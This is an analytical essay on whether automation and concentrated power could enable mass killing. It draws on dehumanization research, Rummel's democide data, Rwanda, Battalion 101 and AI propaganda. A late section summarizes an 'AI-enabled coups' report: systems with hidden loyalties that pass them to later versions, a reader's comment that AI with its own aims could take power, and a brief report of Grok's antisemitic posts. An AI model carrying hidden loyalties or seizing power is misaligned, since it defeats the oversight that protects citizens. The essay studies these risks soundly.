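The psychologist Harriet Over, in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, doubts that perpetrators see their victims as less than human. In a 1939 text, the Nazi writer Hermann Esser called Jews parasites and worms, but he also called them swindlers and thieves, words that describe people. Perpetrators also humiliate their victims and make them watch one another die, which would be pointless if the perpetrators thought their victims had no human feelings. Over argues that seeing a group as human can even endanger it, because spite, cunning and disloyalty are human traits that make people seem threatening.

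She also questions the link between comparing people to animals and harming them. Rwandan propagandists called Tutsi snakes, but American revolutionaries chose a rattlesnake to represent themselves. People take good care of babies and pets while crediting them with few of the traits that psychologists list as distinctively human. She thinks these lists are one-sided because researchers asked how humans differ from other species. If they had asked how humans differ from angels, the answers would have included greed and laziness.

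On her account, propagandists compare people to animals because it is an efficient insult. Calling a group lice presents its members as dirty, dangerous, low in status and all alike. It also suggests exterminating them, as people do lice.

Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) reply in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization* that Over attacks a straw man. They say that psychologists treat dehumanization as a matter of degree and do not claim that it always leads to harm. They also point to evidence that dehumanization and dislike are only moderately correlated and that each predicts behavior independently of the other. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020) agree in *Commentary on Over (2020)* that she exaggerates the theory, but concede that she has found an untested assumption in it, namely that people who recognize a human mind in someone will feel moral concern for that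 person.

In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, Over answers that a theory with so many exceptions should specify what would count against it. She proposes a test using unpleasant human traits such as spite and jealousy. If people dehumanize outsiders, they should attribute fewer of these traits to them too, whereas prejudice would lead them to attribute more. When Florence Enock, Over and colleagues ran tests of this kind in 2021, participants attributed more of the good human traits to their own group and more of the bad ones to the other group, the pattern expected from prejudice. A later paper on Haslam's two forms gives a similar result in its title, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions*.

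These results cast serious doubt on the indirect measures, which may have been measuring prejudice rather than dehumanization. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people hurt others more readily when they ignore what those others feel. Over and Rai's team largely agree that people who hate a group and want to punish it usually see its members as human and guilty.

### Economic redundancy and the language of productivity

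Indifference is probably a greater danger than hatred to people who have lost their economic value. Someone could want the land, electricity or tax money that supports a laid-off clerk without hating her. A government that cut her food supply to save that money would be harming her for gain. Because the gain would be so small, a mild scruple might be enough to protect her, so anything that weakened that scruple would matter a great deal. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which involved people replaced by machines. The closest finding concerns sweatshop workers, whom employers still need.

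Hatred could still develop later. If unemployed people rioted, or voted to confiscate AI companies' profits, their opponents might come to see them as criminals who deserved punishment.

Some dehumanizing language expresses indifference. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose work Haslam summarizes, lists ways of treating people as objects, including treating them as tools and as interchangeable. Calling people "parasites" combines the animal form of dehumanization with the economic accusation that they consume without contributing. Haslam notes that people have long used the word for those with cognitive disabilities, whom the Nazis called "useless eaters".

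Most talk about obsolete jobs is not dehumanizing. The claim that AI will replace translators, for example, is a forecast about an occupation, and it may be correct. In 2016 the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote of a coming "useless class", but he meant it as a warning. In late 2024 the startup Artisan put up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans" and promised software that would not complain about work-life balance. The advertisement treats ordinary human needs as defects in a machine, which is close to Haslam's second form, but it does not suggest that anyone should lose their rights.

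A more useful sign would be language that moves from judging jobs to judging people, and then to what those people are owed. "We no longer need this work" is an ordinary business statement, but to say that "people who do no work should not vote" or "should not receive expensive medical care" is to rank people by output and penalize those who produce nothing. Such language is more serious from a minister drafting a law than from a company seeking attention.

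Even official language of this kind does not always lead to killing. From 1961 the Soviet Union prosecuted people without regular jobs as "parasites", including the poet Joseph Brodsky, whom a court sent into internal exile in 1964. But the aim was to make them work, and a government that had automated its economy would not need their labor.

### Facebook and the Rohingya

The violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar, is the best-documented case of dehumanizing language spreading through social media before and during mass killing. In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of murder, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

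Cardiff University's *How Dehumanization Works* places militant Buddhists' talk about the Rohingya alongside Nazi propaganda. In 2018 Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images on Facebook attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. Some called them dogs or maggots, some called them rapists, and some urged people to shoot them. Together they show the mixture of animal and criminal labels that Over describes.

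Investigators have established that the army ran part of this campaign. The New York Times reported in 2018 that hundreds of military personnel had run fake accounts and pages, some of them posing as fan pages for pop stars. United Nations investigators later traced a network of seemingly unrelated pages to the military. Facebook was unprepared. According to Reuters, it had only two people who could review reports in Burmese in early 2015. It did not remove the army chief's account until August 2018, and that November it admitted that it had done too little to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. In 2022, Amnesty International argued that the company's algorithms had actively promoted the hatred because it drew reactions from users.

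Nobody knows how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. The United Nations mission criticized the company severely, but said the effect of the posts on real-world violence still needed independent study. Campaigns in Myanmar had driven out about 200,000 Rohingya in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992, before Facebook existed. In 2017 soldiers acting under orders did much of the killing. The posts may have mattered more by making the wider public indifferent to the army's actions, or even supportive of them. That would fit the explanation Rai and colleagues give for Nazi propaganda, but nobody measured this effect at the time.

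Better causal evidence comes from studies of much less severe violence. The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. They found that when hostility to refugees rose on Facebook, attacks increased more in towns where many people used the site. Outages of Facebook or the internet weakened this link. Social media can therefore increase hate crimes by private citizens. Müller and Schwarz did not study whether it can make a government more likely to order a massacre, or soldiers more willing to carry one out.

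### Generative AI and incitement

Myanmar's army needed hundreds of people to run its campaign, but with generative AI, a much smaller team could produce as much material. Just Security's *When AI Fuels Atrocities* describes early uses in unstable or authoritarian countries, including AI-generated news presenters who delivered government propaganda in Venezuela and invented "pan-Africanists" who praised the military rulers of Burkina Faso. These examples are political propaganda rather than calls to kill, and the article gives no evidence that they led to violence.

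The article also warns that AI could fit propaganda to each person's beliefs, but research on persuasion gives this only limited support. In a 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The models changed opinions, mainly by supplying large numbers of factual claims, but tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point. The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Persuading someone about a tax or a health policy is very different from persuading them to join in murder or accept it, and ethical rules prevent researchers from testing the latter.

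Fabricated evidence may be more dangerous than clever argument. In September 2017, chain messages in Myanmar warned Buddhists of a coming Muslim attack and Muslims of a coming Buddhist one. Generative AI could add a convincing video to such a rumor. If Rai and colleagues are right, a fake video of a crime would also give viewers a reason to want punishment, which an animal insult cannot do. The same technology helps perpetrators afterward. Just Security reports that parties in court have tried to dismiss genuine evidence of grave abuses as AI-generated.

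Control over widely used AI systems is a further risk. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologized and blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours. The effect was apparently accidental, but the owner of a popular system could make such a change deliberately and keep it in place.

AI also makes hateful posts easier to find. A shortage of Burmese speakers would be a smaller obstacle today, because language models can read Burmese. But a company must still choose to look for hateful posts, and in January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, loosened its rules on hateful speech and limited its automatic searches to the most serious violations.

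### Experiments on automation and attitudes to other people

AI might also change how people see one another even without propaganda. The few experiments on this have produced conflicting results. Armin Granulo and colleagues found in 2024 that people managed by an algorithm were more inclined to treat coworkers as objects, and less inclined to help them, than people managed by a human. Hye-young Kim and Ann McGill found that when people saw social and emotional abilities in machines, they rated other humans as less human and became more willing to accept bad treatment of employees.

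Joshua Conrad Jackson, Noah Castelo and Kurt Gray reported a more hopeful result in 2020, from six studies with 3,312 participants. Reminding people of robot workers made them less prejudiced against other races and religions. In a simulated economy, it also led them to divide wages more equally between their own group and others. The researchers think robots make the differences between humans seem smaller. Yet Monica Gamez-Djokic and Adam Waytz found that people who worried more about automation had more negative views of immigrants. Both results could be true if robots reduce prejudice when people simply compare them with humans, but increase it when robots threaten jobs and people look for human rivals to blame.

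None of these studies involved serious harm, and in all of them the people being judged could still find work. The studies also didn't test how an official decides about people whom a computer has already sorted, which may be the situation that matters most. Software that recommends whose benefits to stop might show its operator only a case number and a score. In the thumb experiment, a similar lack of personal detail made participants more willing to hurt a man for money.

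## Concentrated power as a condition for mass killing

The harm a callous official can do depends on who can stop him. The American political scientist R. J. Rummel wrote, "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely," in *20th Century Democide*, the opening chapter of his 1994 book *Death by Government*. He believed that unchecked power predicts how many people a government murders better than poverty, culture or ethnic divisions do. Later researchers have confirmed part of this claim but disagree about how much democracy protects people and which people it protects.

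### Rummel's figures and their critics

Rummel coined the word democide for the intentional killing of unarmed people by a government. It covers genocide, mass killing, executions without trial, deaths in labor camps, indiscriminate bombing and deliberate famines. From more than 8,100 published estimates, he calculated that governments had killed almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, over four times the number who died in battle. Fifteen regimes accounted for 151 million of these deaths. Democracies accounted for about 1%, and almost all their victims were foreigners killed in wartime.

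Rummel also scored each regime on a scale from democratic to totalitarian, where totalitarian means that the rulers control religion, culture and the economy as well as the state. This score had a correlation of 0.55 with how many of its own people each regime killed (on a logarithmic scale), which would account for about 30% of the variation. It did not predict killings of foreigners. He attributed this to the almost absolute power that armies and intelligence services can hold inside a democracy during a war. For example, the British government hid from Parliament that its bombers were aiming at German workers' homes.

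Critics have mostly attacked Rummel's death tolls. Harff complained in 1996 that he nearly always chose numbers close to the highest guesses. Dulić (2004), in *Tito's Slaughterhouse*, checked his figures for communist Yugoslavia and found that they rested largely on hearsay and biased authors. They were also much too high to fit Rummel's own data on Yugoslavia's population losses. Rummel had assumed that overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. Dulić doubted this, and one reason to agree with him is that estimates cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit.

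Even so, Rummel's ranking of regimes may be more reliable than his totals. His lowest figure for totalitarian regimes is higher than his highest figure for other dictatorships, and his lowest figure for those dictatorships is higher than his highest for democracies. In *A Reply to Rummel* (2004), Dulić left open whether better data would change the results much.

Colonial deaths are a bigger problem for the ranking. In *Reevaluated democide totals for 20th C. and China*, Rummel (2005) raised his total for the century from 174 million deaths to 262 million. He added 38 million for a famine in China and 50 million for European colonies, where he had previously counted only 870,000. About 10 million of the colonial deaths came from an estimate for the Congo Free State, and the other 40 million were little more than a guess. If democracies such as Britain and France caused half of those 40 million,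 their share of the world total would be about 8% instead of 1%.

Rummel denied that killings in the colonies of European democracies weakened his claim that unchecked power kills. He noted that King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his personal property, and that French officials hid from the public at home what they did in France's colonies. This defends his claim, but it also means that a democracy can rule people who have no vote as a dictatorship would.

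### Why later studies disagree

Harff calls a regime's power a "permissive condition", meaning that it makes mass violence possible without being its root cause. Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. In democratic Sri Lanka, government military squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 members and suspected supporters of a rebel party in 1989 and 1990. Harff's statistical work still found that, among states in severe crisis, autocracies were three and a half times as likely as democracies to commit genocide or politicide, with her other risk factors taken into account.

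In *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (2006), Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat collected 163 episodes of killing by states between 1820 and 1998, including some with fewer than 1,000 deaths, and recorded whether one had occurred in each country in each decade. Such killing was somewhat less common in more democratic countries in the 20th century (a correlation of −0.16), but considerably more common in them in the 19th (0.42).

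Much of this reversal comes from colonial conquest and the killing of indigenous peoples. Researchers measure democracy by how openly a country chooses its leaders and how much it limits them, so a country can score highly while its government kills people who have no vote. Easterly and colleagues point out that most victims of democratic governments had no vote. Many colonies are also missing from the data because they had no democracy score of their own.

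Easterly and colleagues found that the apparent benefit of democracy disappeared once they controlled for income, much as it did in the oil study by Esteban and colleagues. But rich countries are usually democratic, so the two effects are hard to separate. Only countries with a perfect democracy score for a whole decade still had a clearly lower risk of mass killing, roughly 6% per decade instead of the average 17%. The contrast in deaths is much greater. The most democratic quarter of the sample accounts for only 0.1% of those killed, although the sample lacks several large cases, including Cambodia and Rwanda.

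Another reason for the disagreement is that democratizing countries differ from established democracies. In *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005), the sociologist Michael Mann argued that countries in the early stages of democratization are more likely to carry out murderous ethnic cleansing than stable dictatorships. Democracy means rule by the people, and politicians can define "the people" as one ethnic group. The danger is greatest where two groups claim the same territory for their own state and each has some chance of getting it. Mann also argued that settlers who governed themselves were often more murderous than colonial officials who answered to a distant government.

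Rwanda and Burundi fit part of this argument. Harff cites both as countries where failed attempts at democracy contributed directly to mass murder. In Burundi, Tutsi officers murdered the first elected Hutu president in October 1993, a few months after he took office, and massacres of both groups followed. Rwanda's genocide began while extremists were resisting an agreement to share power.

Mann's argument conflicts less with Rummel's than it seems. Many of the regimes he describes had abandoned democracy by the time they killed. The Young Turks, for example, restored the Ottoman constitution in 1908 but ruled as a dictatorship from 1913, two years before the Armenian genocide. Mann also considers long-established democracies the safest regimes for their own citizens. The combined evidence suggests that people are safest where they have full political rights protected by old, stable institutions.

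### How divided power restrains rulers

Rummel thought that freedom prevents mass murder by giving people conflicting loyalties. A government minister may belong to a church, a party and a professional association, each with its own interests. It is hard to get many such people to agree to kill their fellow citizens, and anyone who objects can tell a journalist.

Elections let people remove a government that harms them, but a small minority can lose every election. Courts can protect that minority if officials obey their rulings. Newspapers and opposition parties can alert people who are not in danger, which sometimes helps even victims who cannot vote. Foreign campaigners publicized the atrocities in Leopold II's Congo, Belgium took the colony from him in 1908, and conditions gradually improved under parliamentary oversight.

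Rival politicians and generals can also block or overthrow a leader, and soldiers may refuse his orders. In *To Kill or To Protect*, Colaresi and Carey (2008) found that the effect of large security forces on the risk of genocide in a collapsing state depends on whether institutions constrain the head of government. An unconstrained leader is more likely to use extra troops to kill the public than to protect it. *Rulers as Mass Murderers* makes the related argument that constitutional limits on rulers protect civilians and that studies should measure those limits separately from elections.

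This distinction matters for an AI transition. A government could keep holding elections after it stopped obeying courts and answering to parliament, and the evidence suggests that people would then be in more danger.

### The Great Leap famine

Rulers nobody can remove may also cause mass death without planning to kill. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a democracy with regular elections and a free press. Journalists report hunger early, and a government that ignores their reports expects to lose the next election. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed two to three million people in India under British rule, but the country has had no famine on that scale since independence.

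China had a far worse famine. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to catch up with Western industry. His government forced peasants into communes and sent many of them to make steel. Rummel describes how local managers, afraid of missing their quotas, reported harvests far larger than the real ones. Senior officials believed these reports and exported food. Sen noted that at the height of the famine, the authorities thought they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against others who thought the same, which made honest reports even more dangerous. Most estimates of the death toll are between 15 and 45 million.

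At first Rummel did not count the deaths in China's Great Leap Forward famine as murder, because he thought Mao had been misled and had changed course when he learned the truth. In 2005 a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday convinced him that Mao had known from the start and did not care. Many historians of China dispute the book's use of sources, so it is weak evidence for adding 38 million murders to the world total. But the peasants were no safer if Mao was misinformed than if he was indifferent, because they could not remove him in either case.

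AI could help with misinformation, for example by estimating harvests from satellite images, but it would not make an indifferent ruler act on the results. Sen's argument also has limits, because elections draw attention to sudden disasters much better than to constant deprivation. He and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it caused more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had.

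### What AI could replace

Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, thinks AI could make these restraints ineffective without anyone abolishing them. A small group might seize a government outright, or become so rich that governments cannot refuse its demands. People might also notice too late, because AI development is fast and secret and because they rely on AI advisers that favor the companies that built them. Hadshar worries most about these processes strengthening one another.

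Mann's earlier work, *The Sources of Social Power*, helps to show what would change. It divides power into four kinds: ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one kind into another, as when a billionaire pays for an election campaign, but different people usually hold them. A general cannot run a supermarket chain, for example, so people with one kind of power need the cooperation of people with the others.

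Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make economic power less dependent on ordinary people. Hadshar argues that AI would also let owners turn money into labor much faster. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Organizations of this size have to recruit people with the right skills, persuade them to cooperate and coordinate their work. Someone with enough computing power could instead run more copies of an AI system.

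Rulers gain ideological power through teachers, clergy, journalists and party members, who may change the official message or stop believing it. AI systems could write the message and answer questions about it without such doubts. One objection is that people would distrust a machine that praised its owner. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar replied that people have learned to believe much of what they read on the internet. She also expects events to move so fast that journalists and judges will need AI to keep up.

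Military power depends on soldiers, mechanics and drivers. AI could do some of their work, which might allow very few people to carry out a coup. Political power depends on officials to collect taxes, keep records and carry out decisions. Any of them can delay an order or leak it to the press, but AI systems could be built to do neither. Hadshar described to Qureshi a future in which American parties still contest elections but choose their candidates with AI supplied by large technology companies. The candidates compete by offering larger payments to people without jobs, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

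If the same AI systems could do the work behind all four kinds of power, whoever controlled them would no longer need the cooperation of people who hold other kinds of power. This is an inference from Mann's theory, which he did not write with AI in mind. Such independence would also require one group to gain a large and lasting lead. Hadshar accepts that this may not happen, because rival developers could keep pace, powerful people who stand to lose would resist, and AI could make it easier for ordinary people to organize.

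### Whether total dominance would bring peace

Concentrated power might reduce violence. People rarely fight when they are certain to lose, and a ruler whom nobody can overthrow has less reason to terrorize them. 80,000 Hours argues that rulers whose position was guaranteed forever would have no rational reason to torture dissidents, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. This agrees with the formal model's result for completely powerless people. Harff found that regimes drawn from an ethnic minority are particularly likely to use genocidal methods against the majority, which also fits, since such regimes have good reason to fear being overthrown.

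For 25 years after the Cold War, the United States had no serious rival and wars between states were rare. People who think a dominant power keeps the peace can cite this period, but it is evidence about relations between states, not about mass killing within them. The Rwandan genocide took place in the same period, and the United States chose not to stop it.

Evidence from inside states is less reassuring. In 1937 and 1938 Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people, although no remaining organized opposition could have removed him. He may still have felt threatened, and Rummel argued that absolute power makes rulers fear plots. A ruler with AI surveillance might feel safer, or might see plots everywhere because the system reported every complaint.

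Leopold had overwhelming power over the Congolese, and his agents killed and mutilated people to make them collect rubber. An automated economy would remove that motive, but rulers could still want land or believe that some people ought not to exist.

If nobody can resist, how people are treated depends on the values of those in control. Some people who work on AI conclude that the priority is to make sure that whoever dominates is benevolent. But good intentions cannot replace divided power for long, because rulers change their minds and have successors, and a population without power over them could not hold them to their original values. Past tyrannies also had outside rivals. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union fell behind its competitors. Hadshar points out that a single world power would have no such rivals.

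Dividing power also has risks. Competing AI powers might fight one another or neglect safety to stay ahead, and dangerous technology would be in more hands. These risks are a reason to consider a single dominant power, but it would first have to defeat or absorb all the others. As Harff notes, the political scientist Matthew Krain found that genocides and politicides often occur just after an abrupt transfer of power, when new leaders suppress their opponents. The struggle for dominance might therefore be violent even if secure dominance turned out to be peaceful.

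## The many people a mass killing needs, and what automation changes

A ruler cannot carry out a mass killing alone. People have to find the victims, guard them, move them and kill them, while others keep the railways, radios and tax offices running. If enough of them refuse, the killing stops or never begins. Some writers fear that AI could do this work instead. How much protection people would lose depends on how many helpers past killings needed and how often those helpers refused.

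### How many people took part in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in control of Rwanda's government organized the murder of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Estimates of the number of killers have ranged from tens of thousands to three million, which would mean that every Hutu adult took part. Dividing the death toll by an average number of victims per killer does not give a reliable count. Human Rights Watch points out that a soldier firing into a crowd may have killed dozens or hundreds of people, while a group with clubs sometimes killed one person together.

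Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, counted attackers instead. In 2002 he interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons, most of them chosen at random from those who had pleaded guilty and been sentenced. He asked each man how many people had joined his attack and how many cellules they came from. A cellule was the smallest unit of local government, and Rwanda had about 6,300. The average was 22 attackers per cellule. He multiplied this by the number of cellules where he believed genocide had taken place, and adjusted the result.

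| Step in the estimate | Perpetrators |
|---|---|
| 22 attackers in each of 5,852 cellules | 128,744 |
| 30 to 35 per cellule over the whole genocide, plus 10,000 soldiers and militiamen | 185,560 to 214,820 |
| Fewer per cellule in 11 districts that had few attacks | 178,300 to 207,560 |
| Final range, rounded | 175,000 to 210,000 |

Only the figure of 22 comes directly from the interviews. Straus used his own judgment to raise it to between 30 and 35, allowing for people who joined on other days, and this adds between 47,000 and 76,000 people. But a later study using a different method came close to his total. *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* estimates from convictions that courts found about 230,000 people guilty of violent offenses and more than 600,000 others guilty only of property crimes.

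Straus counted everyone who joined a group that attacked civilians as a perpetrator, so many of his perpetrators killed nobody. His interviewees admitted to an average of 0.7 killings. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they caused a quarter of the deaths, and the remaining 20,000 soldiers, militiamen and zealots killed almost 19 people each. The interviewees were prisoners, who have reasons to understate what they did. If the true rate was double, ordinary participants caused half of the deaths. Straus does not trust the exact numbers, but he thinks a small, armed minority probably did most of the killing.

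The economist Thorsten Rogall stresses that so many people could be killed in about 100 days only because civilians took part on a huge scale. This is compatible with Straus's view, because civilians could be essential to the genocide even where soldiers fired most of the shots. Civilians searched houses and fields, stood at roadblocks and knew which of their neighbors were Tutsi.

Straus's range amounts to 14% to 17% of Hutu men aged 18 to 54, a very high level of participation compared with other genocides. The genocide went ahead even though about five in six of these men did not take part. Organizers need a willing minority and a majority that does not obstruct them.

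The killing itself can take even fewer people. At Treblinka, 25 to 35 Germans and 90 to 150 auxiliary guards oversaw the murder of roughly 900,000 Jews, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. They relied on many more railway workers, officials and police to identify the victims and bring them there, and they forced prisoners to do much of the labor in the camp. So the work that needed the most people to cooperate was mostly administrative and logistical, and AI may take over that work sooner than it replaces soldiers.

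### Why most of the policemen agreed to shoot

Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, many of them middle-aged and working-class, from around Hamburg. On July 13, 1942, their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish town of Józefów. He offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning, who read some 30 volumes of court records about the unit, describes the offer in Psychiatry Podcast's *Ordinary Men Transcript* and says it remained in effect afterward.

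About a dozen men accepted immediately, and more dropped out during the day. The others shot around 1,500 people. Over the following months the battalion shot at least 38,000 Jews and helped to deport another 45,000 to Treblinka. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (2024), an excerpt from the book he first published in 1992, estimates that perhaps 10% of the men, and certainly no more than 20%, did not become killers. Fear of punishment does not explain why the rest killed, because defendants in hundreds of postwar trials could not document one case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

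Browning considered several explanations, including careerism, obedience, propaganda and the brutalizing effect of war, and found that each applied only in part. He gave particular weight to conformity. A man who refused left an ugly job to his comrades and risked their contempt, so those who did often said they were too weak, which avoided criticizing the others.

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen used much of the same testimony to reach a different conclusion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996). According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?*, he argued that the men killed because, like most Germans of the time, they thought exterminating Jews was just. He considered it most important that they could have refused. Kurzweil, in an essay on the controversy, notes that Goldhagen emphasized that the men treated killing as "work". Goldhagen also accused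 Browning of believing former policemen who had good reason to hide their antisemitism from prosecutors.

Browning replied that the battalion included 14 men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up in Germany's political culture but apparently behaved much like the others. This evidence is thin because it concerns so few men and relies on scattered testimony. Genocides in Rwanda, Cambodia and elsewhere are stronger evidence that killers do not need a specifically German hatred, but hatred may still have been important in this battalion.

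The dispute affects how much AI could change. If Goldhagen is right, a government needs a population that has learned to hate the victims. Most governments do not have one, so machines would remove a substantial barrier. If Browning is right, a government can get enough killers by putting almost any group of men in a unit together, so people's reluctance to kill was never much protection.

### Who has managed to stop a killing by refusing

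Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, an officer in Battalion 101, refused from the beginning to take part in shootings. According to LitCharts' study guide to *Ordinary Men*, he put his refusal in writing and asked for a transfer to Hamburg. His superiors gave him other duties and eventually let him go. His refusal kept him from becoming a murderer, but other officers led his men on the killing operations, and there is no sign that it saved the battalion's victims.

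The same person could both kill and save. Luft (2014) retells the case of Marthe, a Tutsi girl whom a soldier wanted to shoot because she had not returned his greeting. A militiaman who knew her, and who had killed other Tutsi that same day, pushed the soldier away and paid him to leave. Luft (2015), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of Action at the Micro Level of Genocide*, objects to sorting people in advance into perpetrators, bystanders and rescuers, because some moved between killing, holding back and saving. If she is right, the people who carry out a massacre are less reliable than their numbers suggest. A machine would not know any of the victims and could not be bribed to let one go.

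Officials could do more than individuals, but only while they kept their posts. In Butare, in southern Rwanda, the prefect Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana largely held back the killing for about two weeks. The government then dismissed him, the massacres spread, and he was among the dead. Luft cites Butare as the sort of moderate stronghold that outside powers could have supported. Straus found genocide in all but one of the 134 districts under government control. Local refusal or luck prevented it in Giti, further north, where the mayor opposed the violence and rebel troops arrived before anyone replaced him.

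Armies have refused with more success. In August 1942 Mussolini agreed to hand over the several thousand Jews in Italian-occupied Croatia to Germany and its Croatian allies. His generals and diplomats found reasons to delay until Italy left the war in September 1943, and most of the Jews survived. The Germans could not simply bypass the Italian army, because it controlled the territory and they wanted it as an ally.

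Bulgaria, another German ally, shows that a state's refusal can save many people and still leave others out. In March 1943 Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of its parliament, organized a protest by members of the governing majority against the planned deportation of Bulgarian Jews. Leaders of the Orthodox Church protested too, and the government backed down. About 48,000 Jews in Bulgaria proper survived the war, though many were expelled from their homes and made to do forced labor. But Bulgarian officials deported more than 11,000 Jews from the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia that Bulgaria occupied. These Jews were not Bulgarian citizens and had few defenders in Sofia, and the Germans murdered nearly all of them.

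Nobody has worked out how often refusal prevents mass killing. A general who talks a president out of a massacre may leave no record, so the known cases probably understate the effect of refusal. Those cases suggest that refusal works when the killers cannot replace or get around whoever refuses. They could easily replace a policeman like Lieutenant Buchmann, but not an allied army in control of a region. Automation would matter most if it made whole armies and ministries as easy to replace as individual policemen.

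### Seizing power and killing without human allies

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let the few people who controlled it take over a country without winning over its soldiers and officials. The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state might order AI systems for the army and the civil service that obey him personally, where human staff would owe some loyalty to the law. Someone at an AI company might hide a loyalty in a system that appears neutral, and the system might pass it on as it helps to build later versions. Generals who would never join a conspiracy might then buy such a system without knowing about the hidden loyalty. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, break into computer networks and design weapons faster than anyone could respond.

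Davidson and his coauthors focus on who rules, and a coup can succeed with few deaths. *Populectomy.ai*, an online essay by Kallay, argues that AI will lead to violent population reduction on an enormous scale. In Kallay's account, large societies exist because killing many people takes many willing helpers, who do not want to be killed themselves, so cooperation has been a better choice than elimination. Kallay expects mass civilization to end when people no longer need human allies to eliminate their rivals. The danger in this scenario comes from human incentives, and the AI systems do what their owners want.

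The cases above support part of Kallay's premise. Killers have always needed helpers, and helpers with enough power sometimes refused. But the organizers of many mass killings found plenty of helpers, and in many periods of peace a majority could easily have destroyed a minority. Those periods must have stayed peaceful for some reason other than a shortage of killers, such as trade, law, conscience or the lack of any reason to kill.

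The argument also gives too little reason to think that rulers who could kill people would want to. In the formal model of mass killing, rulers gain nothing by killing a completely powerless population, and people without weapons, work or allies are hardly anyone's rivals. Kallay's reasoning applies better to groups that still have some power, including other owners of AI. Each group might fear that another would strike first, though if several had automated armies they might also deter one another. Any surviving population might become a threat later, but rulers could also guard against that by disarming and watching people, which takes less effort than a war of extermination.

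### What an automated force would still need

A government that uses machines to kill its population still needs people, as long as people build and repair the machines. A drone needs chips, batteries, spare parts and electricity, and most countries import at least some of these. Workers at a power station or a foreign chip factory could in principle refuse to supply such a government.

Refusal by the workers who supply and power the machines would be a weaker check than refusal by soldiers. A soldier sees the person he is about to shoot and can decline that one order, while a power station worker sees no victims and would cut off hospitals as well as drones by shutting down the station. Suppliers' refusal might also take effect too late. Rwanda's genocide took about 100 days, and a government with a stock of working machines might not need new parts in that time. So dependence on suppliers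 would do more to stop a government from keeping power for decades than to stop a quick massacre. This is an inference from how supply chains work, because no government has yet tried to kill with a mostly automated force.

Robots are still far from being able to maintain such a force themselves. In late 2026, humanoid robots do single, repetitive jobs in a small number of factories. Figure, an American manufacturer, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina over 11 months and helped produce more than 30,000 cars. That job consists of one motion in a place designed for it, and repairing an unfamiliar engine in a muddy field requires much more. Robots are improving fast enough that this gap offers no lasting protection.

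Military machines are further along. Drones cause a large share of the casualties in Ukraine, and in July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade announced that it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People controlled those machines remotely, and others charged, armed and repaired them. This automation moves soldiers out of danger and lets each one do more, but a ruler still needs them, and operators who watch their targets on a screen can still refuse orders.

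Rulers may also hesitate to trust an automated army. Many dictators have divided their forces and set them to watch each other, because an army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him. An AI army makes this problem worse. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power while giving up the human staff who could keep them in check. If the systems were secretly loyal to someone else or had aims of their own, they could then take power from him. Developers might also have trained the systems to refuse unlawful orders.

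This gives cautious rulers a reason to keep some human soldiers, but it doesn't protect people from reckless rulers. Rulers who expect to lose power anyway may accept a large risk that their machines will turn against them, and the population would be no better off if that happened.

### AI in Xinjiang and Gaza

Governments already use AI for parts of this work. In the Xinjiang region of China, police have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and official records and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch examined a police app connected to the platform and reported in 2019 that the app treated much lawful behavior as suspicious. According to Chinese documents published that year by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform listed 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in a single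 week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the documents call education and training.

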